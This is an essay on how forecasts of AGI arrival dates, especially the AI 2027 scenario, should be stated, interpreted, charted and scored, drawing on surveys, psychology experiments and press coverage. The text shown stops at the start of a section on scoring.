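"One plausible outcome" can describe either the peak of a distribution or its early tail. In April 2025, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, though he thought it was less likely than not to arrive by the end of that year. For Toby Ord, a date that early is in the tail. The Forethought essay gives his 80% range for transformative AI as 3 to 100 years from early 2026, which excludes 2027. But according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. Both men could therefore call a 2027 scenario possible, but if 2027 passed without AGI or transformative AI, that would match Ord's expectations and count at least slightly against Kokotajlo's 2025 forecast.

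Ord treats a person's 80% range as the set of dates the person finds credible, which suggests a usable threshold. By that rule, a date is plausible if it falls between the person's 10th and 90th percentiles. The choice of 80% is arbitrary, but a reader who knows the rule can at least tell which dates "plausible" excludes.

Which scenario is "most likely" also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. The early-2026 forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord reproduces peaks in 2028, during the current US presidential term. Ord splits the same forecast by term and gets 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term is therefore the most likely, even though the most likely single year falls in the current one. A newspaper could write opposite headlines from this forecast, so a forecaster who calls a scenario the most likely one should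 say which alternatives they compared it with.

### Why a minority probability can justify action

Ord asks what a mayor should do on hearing that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting within a year. The experts consider it credible, and even likely, that the volcano won't erupt, but the mayor would be reckless to rely on that.

Suppose that preparing the town for an eruption costs $5 million and would prevent $60 million of losses (both figures are invented). The expected saving is the probability of an eruption times $60 million, so preparing is worth the money if that probability is above about 8%. At 20%, the expected saving is $12 million. At 2%, it is only $1.2 million, and the mayor should spend the money on something else. If the 20% is right, there is an 80% chance that no eruption happens and the preparations look wasted, but preparing is still a good decision.

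Telling the mayor that "an eruption could happen" would not have helped, because that is true at both 2% and 20%. The exact figure matters less than which side of the threshold it falls on. The mayor would make the same decision at 20% as at 30%, but a different one at 2%.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. If the preventable loss is $6 billion instead of $60 million, the threshold drops below 0.1% and the mayor should prepare on almost any forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that the same reasoning can justify nearly any level of precautionary spending on AI. They also list harms that precaution can cause, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups, or research that nobody pursues. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so they are easy to leave out of the calculation.

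High stakes also don't justify raising the probability itself. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% but announces 30% because a catastrophe would be terrible has counted the harm twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. Governments are at least as tempted to make the opposite error. Ord expects many ministers to hear that experts are uncertain and pick whichever credible date suits them. Wide uncertainty makes it hard to prove them wrong, but they would be ignoring the other dates, which hold most of the probability.

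A less-than-even chance of early arrival does not make haste the right choice in every decision. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. On those figures, a new book would probably have its impact before transformative AI arrives. Ord wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it rather than hedging.

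### Ranges and scenarios instead of a single number

Some philosophers think that a precise figure such as 30% implies more knowledge than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates the difficulty with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. With no further information, it seems fair to give a probability of 1/2 to a side shorter than half a foot. But the same cubes have faces of up to one square foot, and a cube with half-foot sides has faces of a quarter of a square foot. Spreading probability evenly over area therefore gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8, a third answer to the same question. A forecaster who knew nothing about AGI would have the same trouble, since spreading probability evenly over calendar years gives different dates from spreading it evenly over amounts of computing power.

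Critics of precise figures conclude that a person in complete ignorance should give a range of probabilities, possibly all the way from 0 to 1, or no probability at all. A milder form of the argument also works for someone who knows a fair amount. A forecaster may have good reasons to reject a median of 2060 but none to prefer a median of 2031 over 2034. She could report the whole range from 2031 to 2034 rather than pretend to prefer one year.

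Scott Alexander gives two replies on Astral Codex Ten. First, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get 50%, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask. Second, precision can carry information. Alexander cites studies in which events that top forecasters put at 23% happened closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. He also points out that space agencies might act differently if the chance of a crewed Mars landing by 2050 were 25% rather than 5%, though "unlikely" covers both.

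The second reply is strong for elections and weaker for AGI, since those forecasters had justified their extra digits on questions with known answers. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly. His claim that a person with no knowledge at all should say 50% faces the cube problem, though he adds that nobody is really in that position. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that answers his arguments one by one, also attacks his use of 50%.

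A range is a reasonable way to report such beliefs, provided that it rules some probabilities out. "Between 0 and 100%" rules out nothing, and "between 2% and 60%" contradicts few people. "Between 35% and 65%" is loose but still contradicts everyone who thinks the chance is small. A range can also fail to settle a decision. Suppose a mayor should prepare if the probability is above 8%. A forecast of "15 to 40%" is enough to decide, but "5 to 30%" includes values on both sides of the threshold. The mayor then needs a further rule, such as planning for the worst case, and people will disagree about the rule as they did about the number.

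Vaden Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, would drop the expected-cost calculation. In his approach, which draws on Popper, people propose actions, criticise them in proportion to the stakes, and choose the one that best survives criticism. This fairly describes how committees should argue. But "that is very unlikely to happen" is among the most common criticisms of any plan, and to assess it someone has to estimate the probability.

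In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and use forecasts to structure scenarios. They suggest that planners look for futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, then agree on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Some investments, such as expertise in testing AI systems, are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, so the exact odds hardly matter for them.

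That is good advice for spending that is useful in most futures. It is less helpful when a budget runs short, because no agency can prepare for every plausible outcome, and ranking them requires considering how probable each one is. According to the review, the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 has "limited operational consequence". But for an agency planning a four-year programme, those three years could determine whether the work finishes in time.

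Scenario planning also only partly protects forecasters from the charge that their claims are unfalsifiable. AI 2027 describes its story as a best guess and aims for predictive accuracy, so it can't be defended purely as a planning exercise.

### When the claim has content

A claim that a fast scenario is one plausible outcome needs a defined event, a deadline, and a probability or a range narrow enough that an informed person could disagree with it. "Something like AI 2027" is too loose an event, since some of the story will come true and some won't. The claim also needs some indication of where the rest of the probability lies. The forecaster must publish all of this before the outcome is known, for the same reason that Shafer's critic has to bet first. In January 2028, "I only gave it 30%" will be a fair defence only if the 30% is already on record.

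A forecaster who would excuse a miss by saying they gave the event only a 30% chance must also stand by that figure if the event happens, and cannot claim to have predicted it confidently. They would deserve more credit than someone who gave it 2%, but less than someone who gave it 80%.

AI 2027 meets the test of prior publication, though less prominently than it could have. The Astral Codex Ten launch post gave "Sort of no" as the answer to whether the team really expected events to move so fast, but the scenario's introduction left this out for months, and by then many readers had formed their impression of the forecast. The AI Futures Project publishes both men's past medians, including those that look bad in hindsight, so they cannot quietly replace an old forecast with a better one.

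## What does a detailed story add to a probability?

The AI 2027 story can't be more probable than the claim that AGI arrives in 2027, because that claim covers the story and every other way in which AGI could arrive that year. Its detail is still useful because people can check parts of it early and see what the authors assumed. But detail also makes an outcome feel more likely, so a reader may give 2027 a higher probability than the authors did.

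### How details lower the probability

A detailed story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step in it is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Even at 90% per step, it is only about 35%.

Some of the steps in AI 2027 are far from certain. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and, in line with Lifland's rough estimate, gives the story's account of the AIs' goals a 15% chance of being right if it does. The chance of both is 4.5%, before accounting for whether China steals the leading company's model, as it does in the story.

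The 11% is the chance of one path to AGI in 2027. The chance of AGI in 2027 is the sum over all the paths that lead there, including any without theft by China, so this arithmetic is not an argument against AGI arriving that year. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps has to show that AGI needs every one of them.

The sceptic also has to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, because the steps are related. On AXRP, Lifland explained that if AI automates all coding within a year, progress must need less computing power and fewer new ideas than it might have needed, so AGI should follow sooner. Someone who multiplies a low probability of early coding automation by an equally low probability of a fast next stage has counted much of the same doubt twice.

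### Why details persuade

A combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right. In another version, 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated each statement separately, and 36% made the error. Some psychologists have since argued that many people understand the question differently from the experimenters. The error is also much less common when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

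A second experiment is closer to AI forecasting and harder to explain away. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody could have taken the shorter version to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each person saw only one version.

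The effect was smaller in other problems. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the two happening together.

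Tversky and Kahneman tested whether a plausible causal link contributes to this error, using a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% mistakenly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the equivalent error. A plausible causal link therefore accounts for much of the effect, and the AI 2027 scenario contains many such links.

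Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford win did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. Students who were also asked to explain the imagined event were no more affected than those who only imagined it.

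None of these experiments used anything as long as AI 2027, so they cannot show how much it changes readers' probabilities, though they suggest that it raises them. That could be an improvement for a reader who had dismissed early AGI without much thought, and Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted a story partly because it makes the subject feel more real than an abstract argument does. But a vivid story could also raise a reader's probability above the team's own.

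### What a story offers that a percentage doesn't

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

A scenario can also be checked sooner than a lone probability. Nobody can score "30% by the end of 2027" until AGI arrives or 2027 ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores 70%. They also forecast that the leading company would have $35 billion of revenue in 2026. But success on these early items is weaker evidence about the later ones. They say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends, than afterwards,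 when AI in the scenario starts to speed up its own development substantially.

Writing out the steps can also expose an assumption that the forecasters had not examined. The team tried to write a hopeful ending that would work even if a pause of two or three months was too short to make the AIs safe. Lifland recalled that they could not make one realistic, because it required political cooperation they found implausible. A reader who expects governments to cooperate can see where to disagree with the team.

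Finally, a story can serve as a conditional forecast of roughly how AGI will arrive if it comes as early as the story supposes. Someone who gives AGI in 2027 only a 5% chance can still think that AI 2027 describes that case well. AI 2027 presents its pace of progress during 2027 as roughly a median guess, though progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. That pace applies to an early arrival. If Lifland is right that the stages speed up or slow down together, a story set in 2032 would need slower progress between milestones as well as later dates.

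### Why the likeliest steps can make an unusually fast story

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". Some readers objected that always picking the most likely next step produces a story that moves faster than events usually do, because real projects run into delays that add up.

A story that assumes the likeliest duration for every step can be much shorter than the median outcome. In an invented example, ten steps happen in sequence, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking eight. A writer who always picks the likelier duration gets a story lasting 20 months, but the chance that no step is delayed is only about 0.6%. The most likely number of delays is four, which gives a total of 44 months, also the median.

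The 20-month story is still the most likely single path. Any particular sequence with four delays has about a 0.1% chance, but the 210 such sequences together have a 25% chance. A writer could therefore be right to call the 20-month story the most likely one and still badly mislead readers about how long the process will take.

The size of this bias depends on whether the delays are independent. Suppose instead that one unknown fact, such as whether current methods are good enough, makes all ten steps quick or all ten slow. Then there is a 60% chance that the ten steps take 20 months in total, and the fast story is also the typical one. Lifland sees links between the stages in AI 2027, which make its bias smaller than if the stages were independent, but probably don't remove it.

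Medians can't simply be added either. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. The wait for the Automated Coder and the wait from there to TED-AI both have long right tails, so adding the median gap to the median date for the Automated Coder would put TED-AI almost two years earlier than his median for it.

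Choosing the most likely step each time also leaves out surprises. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so the writer never includes it. Yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland and his coauthors tried to avoid making the story too normal, but he thinks they probably should have included more surprises. Some surprises would have sped up AI development, so leaving them out does not always make a story too fast.

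The objection is weaker against the year itself, which came from Kokotajlo's original median and not from adding up steps.

### Should the story have been set later?

When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One critic argued in an online discussion that 2029 or 2030 would have been the natural choice, and that picking the most likely year felt disingenuous. The critic also worried that if 2027 passed without AGI, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their point. A defender compared the scenario to a project that takes four months when planned step by step, but six once the plan allows for delays. The critic replied that 2027 would then be the date if nothing went wrong, and that the authors really expected a later one.

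Lifland answered that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine, provided the authors are open about it. He added that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work, and that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view. But he conceded that pushing for a date between their two views would probably have been reasonable. Kokotajlo has said that the team considered moving everything back a year, but thought this would not change the implications. He said they would have rewritten the story if their modelling had made 2027 implausible.

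For the invented forecaster from earlier, whose median is early 2029, Lifland's rule permits any date from the start of 2027 to the middle of 2034, which is a very wide range. But the critic's alternative of 2029 could also have been too early. The forecaster sees a 68% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of 2027, and a 41% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2029. The forecaster also gives 2029 a lower probability than 2027, so a story set in 2029 would be less likely to have the right year.

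The choice of 2027 was defensible, but the team was less open about it than Lifland's own condition required. According to Kokotajlo, the team disclosed in the website's first footnote that its medians were somewhat later than the story's timeline. The year was much more visible because it was in the title. The AI Futures Project later admitted that it had not reported its old medians "very prominently". Lifland told AXRP that the title made people focus on the date more than the team had expected, though he thought it had mostly moved them in the right direction, towards seeing that AGI could come soon.

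### What the model behind the story could support

The story linked to a timelines model with simulations and charts, which made the date look like the result of a calculation. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model. Many of the critique's points are technical, but several affect what a reader could reasonably conclude from the model.

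The modellers gave a probability of roughly 40–45% to a curve on which the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Before allowing for other delays, AI would therefore be able to do tasks of any length within four years, whether it can now manage tasks of 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. The date depends largely on the choice of formula and hardly at all on AI's current ability. titotal also fitted two different curves about equally well to the same few measurements. By 2030, one had reached tasks of infinite length and the other only tasks of a few months.

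Lifland and his coauthors had also shared a graph comparing new AI systems with their forecast. They had drawn it with a simpler formula instead of the model, chosen so that the superhuman coder would arrive at about the right time for the story. Lifland agreed that the graph was a poor match for the model's simulations and apologised. He added that on a correct graph the new systems would have been slightly ahead of the predicted trend, so the mistake had not exaggerated how fast AI was moving.

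The authors paid titotal $500 for finding errors and agreed to fix several of them, but did not accept that the critique overturned their conclusion. Under their revised model, a superhuman coder still had about a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They argued that any AGI forecast has to rely on some judgement-based estimates, and that theirs was the least bad model available. Lifland accepted that they had not said this prominently enough. He had hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared some readers would then think the model useless.

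On AXRP, Lifland described the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, finished too late to change much in the story. The same people developed both, so the agreement between the forecast and the story is not independent evidence for 2027. Readers could reasonably conclude that experienced forecasters thought 2027 plausible, and could examine their reasons, but getting from the measurements to 2027 required a great deal of judgement. The critique does not show that early dates are wrong, either. titotal sketched six possible curves without endorsing any, and most reached the modellers' thresholds for a superhuman coder within ten years.

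## How should uncertainty about dates be put into words, numbers and charts?

A forecaster should publish the probability that transformative AI will arrive by each of several dates, and put a number beside any word such as "likely", because readers disagree widely about what such words mean. Numbers and ranges seem to do little to reduce trust in a forecaster, at least in the settings psychologists have studied. But numbers can mislead, because experts give very different ones depending on how they are asked.

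### What readers make of "likely"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

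Kent wanted analysts to attach fixed ranges to a few phrases. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take about 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take about 10. The invented forecaster from earlier gives a milestone a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so on Kent's scale it will "probably not" arrive by then. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post clarifying its forecasts recommended this kind of vocabulary.

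Such a scale only helps readers who know it. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very likely" means a probability above 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports were meant to convey. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, even when they had the panel's table of definitions to hand. Their estimates were closer when the sentence itself included the numbers. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern among 10,792 people in 24 countries.

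In a later experiment, readers understood probability phrases best when the numbers appeared in the text beside them. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on the scale that American intelligence agencies now use. On average, readers' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time without any guidance and 66% of the time with the numbers in brackets after each phrase. Readers who had to click through to a table or hover over a phrase to see the numbers did not do substantially better than those with no guidance. A definition of "likely" in a footnote is therefore of little use, and even with the numbers in the sentence, about a third of interpretations were wrong.

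### Whether numbers and ranges cost trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People given the statement recognized that the figures were uncertain, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements that a figure might be higher or lower caused most of the fall, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

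Gaertig and Simmons studied forecasts rather than estimates of existing facts in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event and then judged the advice or chose between advisers. They marked down advisers for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a probability, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

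In the 12 studies in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied by a Confidence Interval?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), 17,615 people predicted things such as sports results and the number of deaths from COVID-19 by a future date, then saw an adviser's best guess. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to adopt the guess when it came with a range. It made no difference whether the range was meant to cover 75% or 95% of outcomes.

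These experiments are good evidence that a forecaster can admit uncertainty without losing an audience, but weaker evidence that people will find a very wide range of dates useful. That is because they tested forecasts of events such as sports results, which are known within days, and no participant was told that an event might be anywhere from one to 25 years away.

### How the question changes the number

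An expert's probability can also depend on the format of the question. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2023 survey by the institute found that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike as a guide, had a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The experiment both changed the format and supplied the examples, so either could be responsible. A forecaster should be especially wary of small percentages for the early or late tail of a distribution, because people may write 5% to mean "hardly any chance".

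The surveys of AI researchers contain a cleaner comparison. Grace and colleagues randomly divided their respondents in 2023. One half gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person answered in the same form throughout. AI Impacts lists the raw median answers for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

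| Asked for a date | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

People who were asked to name dates gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked to name probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, the two groups reached 50% at 17 and 34 years respectively. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such question framing at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year difference here.

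Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, or why the answers differ. Respondents may treat the years in the question as a hint about which dates are reasonable. Grace and colleagues gave the two groups of respondents equal weight, so their well-known date of 2047 falls between the dates at which each group put even odds, about 2040 and about 2057. Individual forecasters can check for the same inconsistency by answering in both forms and working out why their answers disagree.

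Changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team has asked almost identical questions each time, so wording is unlikely to explain why the date for even odds moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the answers from 2024.

Anyone summarizing a survey must also choose which average to report. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey in which experts named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI able to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some experts named very distant years. A newspaper could have printed either as the experts' average. The word "median" is also ambiguous here, because each expert's answer is the median of that expert's own forecast, and 2040 is the median of those answers.

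A combined curve also hides how far the experts disagree. In AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 survey, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, but a quarter of experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. To show this spread, the reanalysis recommends drawing the middle half of the answers as a shaded band around the curve.

When there is no room for a chart, the paper recommends giving the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%, rather than the single year by which it reaches 50%. Its simplest suggested wording is that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This wording is too strong, because a reader could easily miss the 20% chance that it happens before 2048 and the 20% chance that it happens after 2103.

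### The newspapers in January 2026

Press coverage of AI 2027 in January 2026 shows how these distinctions get lost. The AI Futures Project had just published a new model with later dates. It then issued a clarification listing errors in stories by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc.

Some of the stories wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", which also confuses the arrival of AGI with the end of humanity.

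Several papers compared the old mode with a figure from the new model, and the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. For AGI, comparing the mode of 2027 with his January 2026 median of December 2030 makes the delay look like three to four years, but his median had moved by only two to three.

Four of the papers also presented a date from the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, though it was based on Lifland's settings. This was a serious mistake, because the two men's own medians for AGI were about four years apart that month. A note at the top left of the page identified the settings as Lifland's, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default.

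The group accepts some of the blame. It calls the comparison of mode and median wrong but "tricky", because it had not prominently published its old medians or its new mode. Reporters saw 2027 in the title of the old forecast and a different kind of date on the front page of the new model. The clarification gives the modes, medians and model outputs together. Publishing them with the model would have prevented much of the confusion.

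Later coverage repeated the first error. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) correctly says that the authors thought it plausible for AI to surpass people at a meaningful range of tasks by 2027, but its next paragraph calls this "that prophesied AGI moment" and says it is a year away.

Forecasters' own headlines can be just as misleading. Lifland and colleagues titled their November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which leaves out the probabilities in the text and the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. "After all" also wrongly suggests that they had expected 2027 when they published the scenario. Mother Jones quoted a very similar sentence from Kokotajlo, which was fair because he had put it so plainly.

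### Broad timelines, and whether anyone can use them

Toby Ord thinks no single year can sum up a forecast like Kokotajlo's. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about four years away, but his 80% range ran from one year to more than 25. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that almost anyone who heard "4 years" would think it meant three to five. He adds that most people treat a named year as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

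Ord wants people to hold broad timelines as well as report them. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and each should allow for the possibility that the others are right. Most are also unsure themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably. Every forecast in a 2023 summary by the research group Epoch AI had an 80% range at least 50 years wide.

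Ord suspects that some people who argue publicly about timelines have similar distributions and are describing different parts of them. For example, one person says AI could transform the world within a few years and another says it will more likely take 10 to 20, and Ord agrees with both.

The case for broad timelines is weaker when some people have better evidence than others. METR's staff saw Anthropic data that most forecasters haven't, so someone who trusts METR's reading of it has a reason to put more probability on early dates. But most readers can't judge that evidence, and for them expert disagreement is a good reason to stay unsure.

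Ord's advice is harder to follow in conversation. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader described telling friends that AI might transform the world between 2030 and 2040, which most of them found vague and unhelpful. Another reader suggested giving the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, since American universities publish test scores in a similar way. The first reader replied that three numbers would only confuse most people.

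Ord said he didn't know the best solution, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is better than a bare range because it tells listeners that arrival is possible by the first date and probable by the second. But "can't rule out" is as weak a claim as "it could happen". Ord's own forecast could be stated in numbers, as a one-in-five chance within five years and even odds by 2038. Experiments by Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people would receive this better than "we don't know", which is close to the "not sure" that their participants marked down.

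A forecaster can also make a wide range useful by giving the probability that the milestone arrives before a date that matters to the listener's decision. Suppose a student starting a four-year degree in autumn 2025 hears the invented forecast. The student mainly needs the chance that the milestone arrives before graduation in summer 2029, which is about 52%. This probability is as easy to understand as a single year, and much harder to mistake for a promise.

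In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He forecasts adoption separately, with even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Separating the two forecasts makes it clear that he might expect AGI in 2034 without expecting AI to be doing most knowledge-work jobs in 2035.

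In this kind of forecast, "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and the difference can matter a lot. The invented forecaster's probability is 15% on the first reading and 32% on the second.

### Charts of an arrival date

A chart can show the whole distribution, but people misread charts too. In *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, Ibrekk and Morgan (1987) tested nine kinds of display on well-educated people with little technical training. Some of them badly misjudged the mean when shown only a cumulative curve. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended drawing the cumulative curve directly above a density curve on the same scale, with the mean marked on both. For AI dates, it is better to mark the median because the distributions have long right tails.

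Research on bus arrivals is relevant to AI timelines because both involve waiting for something with an uncertain arrival time. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes and colleagues paid people according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. Some saw only a predicted time, while others saw a chart of 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. Those who saw the dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted time. Cumulative curves worked nearly as well, and both charts worked better than written statements of uncertainty.

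A newspaper could draw the invented forecast with 20 dots. Six would fall by the end of 2027, another six in 2028 and 2029, and the remaining eight later, including two after the middle of 2036. Readers could count the dots without knowing what a density curve is. They might still find the chart less useful than the bus passengers in the experiment found theirs, because those passengers could practise on many buses, whereas the milestone arrives only once.

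### One forecast written three ways

Suppose the invented forecaster's milestone is the Automated Coder. A fair headline from April 2025 would be:

> **One-in-three chance that AI can do all coding by the end of 2027, forecaster says**

This wording gives a probability and a deadline, so it is hard to mistake for a prophecy. But a reader can't tell whether the other two-thirds of the probability falls mostly in 2028 or in the 2050s, and "can do all coding" only roughly describes the milestone. Leaving out the year would avoid false precision but lose even more information. For example, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which shows a planner only that the expected dates have moved earlier.

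With more space, the forecaster could publish a full statement:

> As of April 2025, there is a 32% chance that an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by early 2029 and a 90% chance by mid-2036. The most likely single year is 2027, but arrival after 2027 is about twice as likely as arrival by then. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Three engineers, named in advance, will decide whether this has happened. The forecast assumes that the milestone is achievable and that nobody deliberately slows development. The forecaster reached these probabilities by using their own judgement to adjust a model's output.

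The paragraph supplies most of what the newspapers lacked in January 2026. When the forecaster revises it, the new version should repeat the old figures for the same milestone, so that readers don't have to compare a mode with a median. Its main weakness is its length, because an editor who needs one sentence will probably keep only the first probability or the most likely year. The paragraph also gives probabilities for only some dates, so a reader who wants the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 has to guess.

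A table of cumulative probabilities fills in those gaps:

| By the end of | Chance that an Automated Coder exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% |
| 2026 | 15% |
| 2027 | 32% |
| 2028 | 47% |
| 2029 | 59% |
| 2030 | 67% |
| 2035 | 89% |
| 2040 | 96% |
| 2045 | 98% |

Readers can look up the date that matters to them in the table, and subtract one row from another to find the chance of arrival between two dates. The table doesn't show the definition, the assumptions or the reasons, and someone who copies it into a presentation will probably leave them out. It also makes the forecast look more exact than it is. The difference between 47% and 50% for the end of 2028 comes from the formula for the curve, and the forecaster may have no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

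## How is a probability distribution over dates scored?

For each deadline, a scorer compares the probability that the distribution assigned to the milestone arriving by then with whether it did. Scoring can begin before the milestone arrives if the scorer chooses the rule and the scoring date in advance. Until it arrives, the forecaster who thought early arrival least likely will always be ahead, so an early lead is weak evidence of skill.

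### One deadline

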